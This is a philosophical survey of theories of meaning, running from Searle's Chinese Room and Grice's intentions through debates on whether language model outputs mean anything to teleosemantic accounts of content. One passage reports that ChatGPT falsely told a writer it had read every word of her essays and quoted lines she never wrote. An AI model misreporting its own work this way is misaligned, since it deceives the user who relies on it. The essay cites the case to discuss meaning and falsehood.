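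The robot's symbols have the causal links that the room's symbols lacked, and the robot seems to pursue goals. But the man's actual goals are still about shapes. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program. He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would believe it had a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

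### Boden's reply

In her chapter *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden challenged both the robot case and the claim that programs are purely formal. *Boden's Reply*, a summary for a university course, sets out her main points.

The man in the robot does the work of its brain, and Searle expects him to understand Chinese if the robot does. Boden objected that this treats a brain as if it were a person. When someone sees a red apple, the person sees it, while her eye only passes on information about the light. In the same way, a woman who speaks Chinese understands it, but her brain does not. If so, we should expect the man not to understand Chinese, since he plays the part of a brain, and his ignorance is not evidence about whether the robot understands it.

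Boden's other argument is that the man understands the English rules, and could not run the program if he didn't. A computer doesn't understand English, but it does carry out its instructions. Boden argued that programs are *procedural*, meaning that their instructions make things happen when a machine runs them. For example, an instruction to compare two symbols makes the machine compare them. A program is therefore more than a pattern of shapes, and running one involves a minimal kind of intentionality.

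This gives the machine a minimal kind of meaning without a represented goal, much as Sloman's formula for actions does. But that meaning is in the language of the instructions, and the machine may still have no idea what a hamburger is. Searle had already allowed that a running program has one causal power, to produce the program's next stage, but he denied that this amounts to meaning. Boden needs a reason why it does, since turning a key also has an effect on a lock without meaning anything.

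### What the argument leaves open

Sloman argued that Searle had refuted only an extreme thesis, that running a suitable program produces understanding no matter what runs it. One counterexample is enough to refute that thesis, but some ways of running the program might still produce understanding even if the man in the room does not. Sloman thought using the man was a particularly bad way to run it, because he would have to carry out millions of steps and could become tired, bored or stubborn. Sloman agreed with Searle that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers, but not with his other conclusions.

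The two are closer here than their papers suggest. Searle claims only that a program is not enough by itself for thinking, and he accepts that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant powers of the brain. He says that whether a different chemistry could produce those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

Sloman and Searle disagree about which powers matter. Sloman thinks a machine has some of them if its symbols reliably select, compare and change things, as an ordinary computer's do. Searle thinks the computer has nothing relevant that the man in the room lacks. But in the small machine with numbered cells, "7" selects a cell directly, while the man has to read the symbol and decide to obey the rule. Searle would have to show that this difference is irrelevant.

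The dispute is harder to settle because "derived" has two senses. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) distinguishes a causal sense from a conceptual one, in which the idea of a symbol's meaning depends on the idea of a meaningful mental state. The meaning of the "7" is derived in the causal sense, because engineers wired it to its cell, but that doesn't make it derived in the conceptual sense.

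### Purpose or consciousness?

The 1980 paper doesn't identify the brain's special powers. In a 2010 statement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle says that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". He had connected these two in 1990. *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990) argues that any unconscious intentional state must be able in principle to become conscious.

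Searle's argument, which he sets out more fully in the 1992 book, begins with the fact that we always think of a thing in one way and not in others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, if he doesn't know they are the same. Searle calls this feature *aspectual shape*. The man's behaviour can't reveal it, because looking for water and looking for H₂O involve the same actions. Searle thinks a description of the man's neurons wouldn't capture it either.

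A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Only unconscious processes are going on in his brain, so something about them must give the belief its content. Searle says they have that content because they could cause a conscious thought with the same content. On his view, a process that could never cause such a thought has no content. For example, a reflex moves our eyes to keep our view steady when our heads move. Searle says this reflex is only a mechanism, even though it looks as if the brain is following a rule.

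Searle considered the objection that a "zombie", a being without consciousness, could still want water. He replied that nothing would make it true that the zombie wanted water rather than H₂O. Even if it said "water", one could reinterpret its words to fit everything it did.

An opponent can answer that the two desires have different effects, since wanting H₂O tends to lead to thoughts about hydrogen and wanting water need not. Searle would say that one could reinterpret those further thoughts as well. But one could also reinterpret the words that pass through a person's conscious mind, so he has to assume that consciousness gives them a definite meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject his link between consciousness and meaning can hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness.

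Searle's basic requirement, then, is consciousness, not purpose. He says that the aspectual shape of a state must "matter to the agent", but he explains that, in conscious thought, it matters by being the way the agent thinks of the thing, so this isn't a demand that the agent care about something. He also holds that an organism has purposes of its own only if it has conscious intentional states, so a purpose can't be what first gives a creature a mind.

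He lists his own intrinsic states at the time of writing, including a strong desire for a cold beer and a visual experience of many boats on a lake. The desire gives him a goal, but he can see the boats without wanting to do anything about them. This doesn't show that a creature that had never wanted anything could see boats as boats, because he still has a desire, the one for a beer, while he sees them.

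## The view that words need a speaker's intention

Searle could look at the boats on the lake without wanting to do anything about them, but if he had told a friend about them, he would have wanted the friend to believe they were there. Paul Grice based his account of meaning on this kind of intention. In *Meaning*, which he wrote in 1948 and published in 1957, he argued that what a person means by an utterance depends on the effect she intends it to have on someone else's mind.

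### Bells, coats and headlights

Grice distinguished the natural meaning of measles spots from the non-natural meaning of sentences. His example of non-natural meaning is the bell on a bus. Three rings mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. The rings also differ from a rash in that somebody means something by them.

Grice argued that causes and effects are not enough to explain what the bell means. Full buses tend to produce three rings, and three rings tend to make people believe that the bus is full. Putting on a tail coat has similar causes and effects. A man who expects to go dancing will often put one on, and anyone who sees him do it can guess where he is going. But putting on the coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the rings mean "the bus is full". Sloman's causal formulas had a similar problem with keys and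 locks.

Grice appealed instead to an intention with several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates them with a driver who has stopped at a junction at night. A woman in an oncoming car flashes her headlights at him. On Grice's analysis, she means that his lights are off if she flashes hers intending:

1. that he believe that his lights are off;
2. that he recognise that she intends him to believe this;
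3. that his recognising it be part of his reason for believing it.

A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief near the body has only the first intention. He wants the detective to believe that the other man did it, but he hides this wish, so he isn't telling the detective anything. Herod has the first two intentions when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But she will believe it because she can see the head, so he has shown her that John is dead without telling her. Flashing headlights, by contrast, don't prove anything about another car's lights, so the man learns something only by asking himself why the woman is flashing hers.

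Grice did not think speakers plan all this consciously. He said explicit plans are rare, and that we usually presume people intend to convey what their words normally convey.

Even so, the third clause seems too strong. Suppose Rachel has forgotten an acquaintance's name and asks Roger, who says "Rose". He knows that hearing the name will jog her memory, so he doesn't expect her to rely on his intentions. Grice revised his analysis in 1968 so that the speaker intends the hearer to think the speaker believes something. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer dropped the third clause and required instead that the relevant intentions be common knowledge between speaker and hearer.

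These analyses concern *speaker meaning*, what someone means by an utterance on one occasion. Grice distinguished it from *sentence meaning*, what the words mean in general. Neale points out in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* that Grice also tried to explain how what a speaker says can differ from what she means. If a driver says that he is low on petrol and a passer-by answers, "There is a station around the corner," she says only where the station is, but she also means that, as far as she knows, it is open.

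In 1957, Grice tentatively suggested that a sentence's general meaning comes from what people intend to achieve with it. He saw a difficulty in traffic lights, because a change to red means that cars should stop, but it would be odd to say that the city authorities meant this each time the light changed. He still thought there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". By 1968 he was also relying on linguistic rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to think that he reduced sentence meaning entirely to intentions. So even if Grice is right about speakers, a sentence might have a meaning when nobody means anything by it.

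### How words reach a machine

A language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, and no engineer chooses their content. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) describes their thought experiment, in which a hyper-intelligent octopus taps the channel through which two people communicate. It learns the patterns in their messages and eventually, out of loneliness, poses as one of them. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the other person asked something new, such as how to use sticks against a bear.

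Sahlgren and Carlsson objected that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely already wants to communicate, whereas a language model writes only when someone prompts it. They added that an octopus that had read twenty years of internet traffic might give a reasonable answer about the bear. Language models now routinely answer such questions, so the thought experiment wrongly predicted what systems trained on text can write. But a good answer doesn't prove that the word "bear" in it refers to bears.

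People also use words for things they have never met. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke described how a name starts with something like a baptism and spreads from speaker to speaker. A man who has overheard the name "Feynman" in the market can use it to refer to the physicist Richard Feynman, even if he can't tell Feynman from another physicist and has forgotten where he heard the name. He refers to Feynman because a chain of speakers actually connects them, whatever he believes about that chain.

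Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, a causal chain still links his use of the name to the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor. Unlike Grice's three-part intention, the one Kripke requires is about a word and needn't involve anyone else's mind.

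Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, applied this picture to machines. Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Although this falsehood is all Luke has heard about Peano, his word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to the man. A model trained on the text that Luke read got the name from the same people. So it is misleading to say that the model receives only forms, because these forms have histories, and a word's history can fix what it refers to whether or not the user knows that history.

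Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and they don't claim to have settled the question. They allow that membership may require an intention, but only a "lightweight" one that most speakers could not put into words. They see no clear argument that a model couldn't have such an intention.

### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer such an argument:

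1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has communicative intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise starts from ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention decided which meaning "bat" had, even though every listener had good reason to choose the other.

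This supports a narrower claim than they need. Sita's intention selects one of two meanings that "bat" already has in English. A sentence that nobody intended might be ambiguous between them rather than meaningless.

They therefore argue that intentions also determine which language someone is speaking. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in British English it may be about the back of a car. Sita's intention settles which variety she is using. They say this applies to language generally, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect her words to one set of conventions. But Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

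Small children speak without any theory of conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. For example, Sita expresses two concepts with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sporting equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about an animal. She needn't be able to report this intention or have the concept of communication.

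An implicit intention demands much less than the kind Grice described. It requires a thought with a content and a causal route from that thought to the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that speakers need a desire or intention to express the thought and a belief about how others will take it, but these too can be implicit. It isn't clear that any of this amounts to representing a goal. Someone who mutters "bat" when she sees one has a thought that leads her to say the word, but she may not be trying to achieve anything.

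### Whether a model separates the two bats

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by describing how models process text. A model first splits the text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and converts each into a *vector*, a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport, and conclude that nothing in the model corresponds to Sita's two concepts.

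This is true of the vector that enters the model, but the model then computes others from it. Current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass the text through many layers. In these layers, a mechanism called *attention* adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. The later vectors for "bat" will therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use the word "racket" to explain how training could separate two senses of a word. At first, the vectors for its different occurrences vary slightly and at random. The model then learns to predict the words around each occurrence. Some occurrences have neighbours such as "tennis" and "serve", and others have neighbours such as "din" and "banging". Prediction improves if the vectors for the two groups move in different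 directions, so training gradually separates them. As evidence that models do encode and select word senses, the paper cites studies from 2019 and 2021 of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. BERT fills gaps in a text and can use the words on both sides, whereas a chatbot writes from left to right, so the evidence about chatbots is indirect.

If a chatbot separates the senses in this way, and the vector for the animal sense leads it to write "bat", then it has part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. They could reply that the vectors still don't mean anything, because one could interpret any set of vectors in infinitely many ways. But this is a different objection from the claim that the model cannot tell the two bats apart, and it also applies to people, since one could interpret the activity of Sita's nerve cells in many ways too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye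 say that one of her concepts means the animal, but they don't explain what gives it that meaning. Their second premise therefore depends on a theory of how inner states get their content, which Grice's analysis doesn't supply.

They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on them would produce the same model, with the same outputs. So nothing inside the model determines whether its words are English or English*. This is no special problem for machines, because Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had drawn a similar conclusion about people. Putnam described a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone there knows chemistry, nothing in people's beliefs distinguishes them from us, yet their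 word "water" refers to the other liquid.

Randomness is more of a problem, because a chatbot usually chooses each token partly by chance and so may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions. Sita also has many ways to say how to get from one part of New York to another, but they all express the same belief. A model that contradicts itself from one run to the next does not seem to be expressing a belief. But if it names the same station every time and only the wording varies, it differs little from Sita in this respect.

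### Meaning without an intention

In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links, and it praised the essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it wrote that it had read every word, and it quoted lines that she had never written. She concluded that these statements were false, which they could not have been if its outputs meant nothing.

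Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such outputs have only *ersatz* meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote them. The pretence can be useful. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers learn more by taking "bat" to mean the animal than the sporting equipment. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, likewise holds that only people decide whether an output is correct, and only they are responsible for relying on it.

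Stone and Stojnić think that Guinzburg's complaint was literally true. They present the dispute as three propositions that cannot all hold:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim, whereas Stone and Stojnić give up the second. They defend the third by arguing that developers train chatbots to write texts that people rate highly. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will consistently favour texts that convey a particular message, and the ratings don't depend on whether a reader recognises an intention. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot has Grice's three-part intentions, although experiments on planning inside models are also relevant. These reasons are weaker against implicit intentions, which require only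 a thought that leads to words.

Stone and Stojnić use an example to show that what a person's words mean can differ from what the person intends. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. At seven, the nurse gives the medication to Jane. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, since that is what his sentence meant, although he meant something else.

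The doctor does have communicative intentions, so the example shows only that a sentence's meaning can differ from what its speaker intended. Slips of the tongue give Stone and Stojnić better support. If a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats", she has said something false and loses the point, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". Still, she intended to speak English and to answer the question, and a defender of intentions could say that these intentions make her slip a piece of English.

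Stone and Stojnić reply with an account of how people produce words. A speaker's concept activates a word in her mental vocabulary, and the activation spreads to related words. Usually the right word becomes the most active and she says it, but a person thinking of a tennis racket may say "tennis bat". She has used the word this process selected, whatever she intended. The word's identity comes from its history. "Racket" for the sporting equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

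A chatbot also selects words, and it learned them from texts in which they already had these histories. Wind and waves don't select words, so a mark in the sand that looks like "Spain" isn't a word. On this theory, any word that a speaker or machine selects has its ordinary meaning. The name of Kripke's aardvark, "Napoleon", is no exception, because it is a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's name. That is why a single use of "Napoleon" can't refer to both the emperor and the aardvark, as it would have to in "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath."

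The meaning comes from conventions. Stone and Stojnić claim only that chatbots act in accordance with these conventions, not that they take part in them, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. The comparison doesn't exclude intentions altogether, because one could say that the program's moves count as chess only if the people who build it and play against it intend them to. On that view, the meaning of a chatbot's words would also be derived from people's intentions.

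Pronouns are harder, because convention doesn't give "she" a fixed referent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention can settle which woman was wearing the glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Stone and Stojnić answer that the way two statements connect determines what the pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, but to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that people did to Stanley.

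They argue that such rules can override an obvious intention. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to think that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even though "her" would fit Thatcher. But the two halves of the sentence about Phil could still be connected in either way, and something has to settle which. For a human speaker, the obvious candidate is the speaker's intention. For a chatbot, some internal process would have to select the connection, and evidence that models separate word senses doesn't show that they also select connections between clauses.

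The two sides are closer on word choice than their conclusions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a concept that leads to the word, and Stone and Stojnić require a process that selects it. They disagree mainly about whether the word gets its meaning from the speaker's concept or from the word's own history.

### New names and other people's intentions

A name that a model has just invented has no history of use. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rename a historical figure and describe him. Stone and Stojnić report that it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped oversee the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and that it could do so only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes a similar description while thinking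 of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, whose life he has misremembered. They say the text is still about Robespierre because the description fits him. If they are right, the new name can refer to Robespierre without the writer intending to refer to him in particular. Kripke had already allowed that a description can fix what a new name refers to.

Lederman and Mahowald make a weaker proposal about most of what a model writes. In their view, quoted in Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), models copy words from their training data and arrange them in ways sensitive to whether the result is intelligible. The text would then have derived meaning, as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because it preserves what Carson wrote, and a new sentence from a model has no original to preserve.

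Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third proposition instead. In 2025, they defended what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They think people's ordinary descriptions of chatbots are reliable enough to justify revising philosophers' theories of mind to fit them. Stone and Stojnić object that this view does not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, given what we know about how it works.

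Cappelen and Dever argued in 2021 that a system's word can denote the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so it might refer to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. But they overlook the model's later layers, which can use the rest of the conversation to distinguish the two men.

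The intentions could also belong to the designers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and use the same bank. Each automatic message to "Samuel" refers to one of them, although no employee had either man in mind. The names ChatGPT uses could refer in a similarly indirect way, because its makers designed it to give true answers. Stone and Stojnić doubt that this works for chatbots, since no designer decides what their sentences should convey. But *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also relies on Millikan's idea that things can have functions, which don't require anyone to have each sentence in mind.

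### Speaking and understanding

Even if a chatbot writes "The station is closed" and its sentence means that the station is closed, it doesn't follow that the chatbot understands the sentence. Stone and Stojnić imagine a simple program that finds relevant passages and combines them using mechanical paraphrases. They stipulate that the program has no mind, but on their theory its sentences are still meaningful.

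People can also say things that they don't fully understand. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but she doesn't know which sort of bat the speaker had in mind. Later she says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What she has said depends on the other speaker's intention, so she may not know what she has said.

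Even if a chatbot means nothing by its words, that wouldn't show that it doesn't understand. A passenger who hears that the station is closed can understand the announcement without intending to tell anyone anything. On Grice's analysis, a speaker needs purposes to mean something by an utterance, but the passenger hasn't uttered anything. If understanding also requires purposes, it must be for some other reason.

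## The view that functions are enough

A passenger who understands that the station is closed must be in some state that is about the station. According to *teleosemantics*, a state can be about something only because of a purpose, but the purpose can be a function that nobody has in mind. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published versions of this theory in 1984. If it is right, a frog or even a bacterium can have states that are about something without ever forming a goal.

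Its supporters appeal to functions because they want to explain error. Causes alone don't explain why a state that dogs usually trigger is wrong about a badly lit fox, whereas a function is something a part can fail to perform. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, these theories try to derive the difference between accurate and inaccurate states from the difference between working and failing. (Some philosophers think they can explain error without functions.)

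### Where functions come from

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that to state a thing's function, such as the heart's pumping, is to say why it is there. Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into a theory of function based on selection. In Neander's version, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, so that natural selection favoured the genes for that organ.

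A function of this kind depends on the past, so an organ can have a function it can't perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands secreted it. In the best-known rival theory, which the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to the activity of the larger system. Critics object that a gland that contributes nothing would then have no function, and so couldn't fail to perform it.

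The history that gives a part or state its function can be short. An emu's distant ancestors flew, but its wings are no longer for flying, so some theorists count only recent selection. Learning can also give a state a function within one animal's lifetime. And a part can acquire a function because some behaviour uses it. In *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of notes that Millikan edited, Bar-On gives the example of the anhinga, a fishing bird that spreads its wings so that their shadow makes minnows easier to see. The wings didn't evolve for this, but the bird's way of fishing depends on the shadow.

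Searle held that when we say the heart's function is to pump, we add to the fact that it pumps only that we care about survival. On the selected-effect account, we add a claim about the heart's evolutionary history, which would be true even if nobody cared about survival. Searle could reply that this history can't show that a heart *ought* to pump. Most supporters of teleosemantics would agree. By "malfunction" they mean only that a heart isn't doing what past hearts were selected for doing, and they think this modest standard is enough to explain how a thought can be false.

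### How a frog can be wrong

Millikan thinks of every representation as a message between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. Evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Here the producer and the consumers are whole animals, but they can also be parts of one animal.

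A frog's eyes and the visual part of its brain produce a signal when something small and dark moves nearby. The consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Millikan's theory gives the signal's content in three steps:

1. Find the consumer's function. The tongue mechanism has the function of getting food, because frogs whose tongues caught food left more offspring.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the mechanism did this in the way that led evolution to keep it. Millikan calls this the *Normal* way. It need not be what usually happens.
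3. Ask what the signal had to match on those occasions for the mechanism to succeed. There had to be food at that place and time.

So the signal means roughly "frog food, there, now". If a child flicks a pellet of dirt past the frog, the frog snaps, and its signal is false even though its eyes and nerves are working perfectly. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it matched food often enough in the past for frogs to benefit from responding to it.

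The match between signals and the world must also be systematic. When a honey bee returns to the hive from a patch of flowers, it does a dance whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Other bees use the dance to find the flowers. One rule matches every possible dance to a location, so a bee can report a place that no bee has reported before.

Fred Dretske, another early supporter of teleosemantics, discussed a simpler organism in 1986. Some marine bacteria can't survive where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called *magnetosomes*, which point them towards magnetic north and thereby down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, it can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be an example, but he decided that the case was unclear. The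 magnets' function may be to indicate where there is little oxygen, or it may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bar magnet causes no mistake.

Millikan's three steps answer the question. The consumer is whatever makes the bacterium swim, and its function is to get the bacterium away from oxygen. Swimming where the magnets pointed worked in the past because there was less oxygen in that direction. So, as *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explains, the magnets indicate the way out of the oxygen, not north. The bar magnet therefore makes them misrepresent that direction.

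Millikan holds that such a sign both describes the world and directs behaviour, as if it combined "less oxygen that way" with "swim that way". The bacterium doesn't represent safety separately and look for ways to reach it. Ward's test requires a directive state to be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, so "swim that way" may not count as a command. The magnets could still describe where the oxygen is.

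Few people would say that a bacterium understands anything. Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) lists six ways in which human representations go beyond a bacterium's. For example, people can store representations, draw inferences from them and keep statements separate from commands. Her list is close to Sloman's conditions for understanding, so one could combine the two views and say that functions give a state its content, while understanding depends on what else the system can do with the state.

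### Using oxygen and using a sign

The function of the lungs is to get oxygen into the blood. The lungs and muscles are even something like a producer and a consumer, because muscles use what the lungs deliver. But a muscle needs the oxygen itself, and the delivery doesn't have to match some further fact for the muscle to do its work. Nothing in the delivery stands for anything, so the lungs can deliver too little oxygen without misrepresenting anything.

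The frog's signal is different because the tongue mechanism gets no nourishment from a nerve impulse. The impulse is useful only because there is food where the frog snaps. A different pattern of impulses would have worked just as well if the mechanism had evolved to respond to it, whereas a muscle could not have used nitrogen in place of oxygen.

An animal can also use signs about oxygen. Cells beside the arteries in the human neck respond when there is little oxygen in the blood, and their signals make the person breathe faster. On Millikan's account, these signals represent low oxygen, and they are false if a drug sets them off when there is plenty. (Plants also have ways of sensing oxygen, so they are a less simple contrast than lungs.)

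Oxygen also creates a difficulty in the frog example. A frog that couldn't breathe would get no benefit from a fly, so the tongue mechanism could not have done its job in the past without oxygen. The signal might therefore seem to mean "there is food here and enough oxygen in the air". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply on Millikan's behalf: the signal's content includes only conditions specific to the signal. Oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs, so it is not part of the content.

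A sign is a representation in this sense only if it has a producer and a consumer that use it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that this requirement distinguishes representations from natural signs. A doctor can learn from measles spots, but the spots didn't evolve to inform her.

Artefacts can get their functions from the people who make or use them. Someone who uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw gives the screwdriver the function of driving that screw. The addresses in Sloman's small machine would have functions of this kind, since engineers designed the circuits that respond to them. So a teleosemanticist can accept that "7" refers to a cell but will deny that this is reference without purpose.

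### Do desires or learning come first?

Papineau originally gave represented goals a larger role than Millikan did. He began with desires, whose content is the effect that evolution or learning selected them to produce. A desire for food, for example, has the function of getting food. He then explained beliefs in terms of desires. If a belief leads a man who wants food to go to the fridge, its content is that there is food in the fridge, because that condition would ensure that his action satisfies the desire.

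But people also want sunny weather, and wanting it can't help produce it. Papineau could answer that people build such desires out of concepts that already have content from simpler desires. Beliefs are harder to explain, because going to the fridge also depends on a belief about where it is, and on many conditions the man has no beliefs about.

Papineau at first doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with definite contents, but his later account includes them. His *Teleosemantics* (2016) discusses a monkey's alarm call, which is true when the other monkeys' response would help them survive. On this view, represented goals matter for the contents of human beliefs, but simpler animals' states can have content without such goals.

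Dretske instead required that the content of a state help explain what an animal does, which he thought was harder to achieve than it looks. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in shattering it. Likewise, a state inside an animal or machine might carry information and cause behaviour without the information helping to explain that behaviour.

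In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Dretske argued that machines are in this situation. His other example was a dog that can smell marijuana but lacks the concepts to believe that there is any. Beckermann quotes him as saying that machines and dogs can respond to meaningful signs, but "it isn't the meaning of the signs" that explains what they do. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske added that symbols count as information only if they are relevant to whoever manipulates them, and that computers therefore don't really deal with numbers.

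A thermostat shows why wiring is not enough. It contains a strip of metal that bends as the room gets colder and switches on the heating. The manufacturer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, and the thermostat only does what the manufacturer arranged.

In 1988, Dretske argued that learning can make up the difference. Suppose a cat hears someone open a tin, runs to the kitchen and gets fed. The sound produces a state in its brain that indicates food. Being fed strengthens the link between that state and running, and it does so because the state indicates food. From then on, what the state indicates is part of why the cat runs. By this standard, the trained dog also looks like a better candidate than it did in 1985, if its handlers rewarded it for finding marijuana.

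Requiring learning for all content would exclude the perceptual systems that animals are born with, and Dretske later seems to have required it only for content that explains behaviour. His argument about machines is strongest for machines like the thermostat, whose connections people choose. If a machine's own successes and failures shape its connections, then what its states indicate could explain why they came to control its behaviour. One could still object that success makes no difference *to the machine*, but that is asking for more than a history of selection.

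### Fly, food or speck

If every small, dark, moving thing in a frog's pond were a fly, and every fly were small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies and snapping at dark specks would have helped frogs equally. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that we can't tell from a history of selection whether the frog's signal represents flies or dark specks.

The problem remains even if some specks are not flies, because evolution selects for whole chains of effects. Neander imagines antelopes whose blood takes up more oxygen. This lets them graze on higher ground, where the grass is richer, so they are healthier and have more young. All these effects helped the trait spread, and it isn't obvious which is its function. Similarly, the frog's signal helped it respond to specks, catch them, feed itself and reproduce.

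Millikan says the frog's signal represents food, because food is what the consumer needed. Neander looks at the producer. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so she argues that evolution could have selected them only for responding to small, dark, moving things, and that the signal represents those. Manolo Martínez suggests that it represents something like a fly, since flies are the kind of thing that explains why small dark specks are so often nutritious. Nicholas Agar combines Millikan's and Neander's answers into "small, dark, moving food".

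The views differ on when a frog makes a mistake. The table shows what each view implies if the signal occurs in response to a pellet of dirt, an edible beetle, or, because of a fault in the frog's brain, a motionless edible grub.

| View | What the signal represents | Flying pellet | Moving beetle | Motionless grub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | False | True | True |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
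| Martínez | A fly | False | False | False |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | False | True | False |

Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's answer. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which gain a mutation that gives them a brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and evolution favours the mutation only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would run towards it, and they might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them.

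Millikan accepts the result and says that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. She argues that a tortoise could not otherwise represent something as food, because nobody can see nutritional value. Neander's view gives the more natural answer about the kimu and fits better with how scientists explain vision. However, it is a theory of perception, and events that have not happened yet cannot cause a thought about tomorrow.

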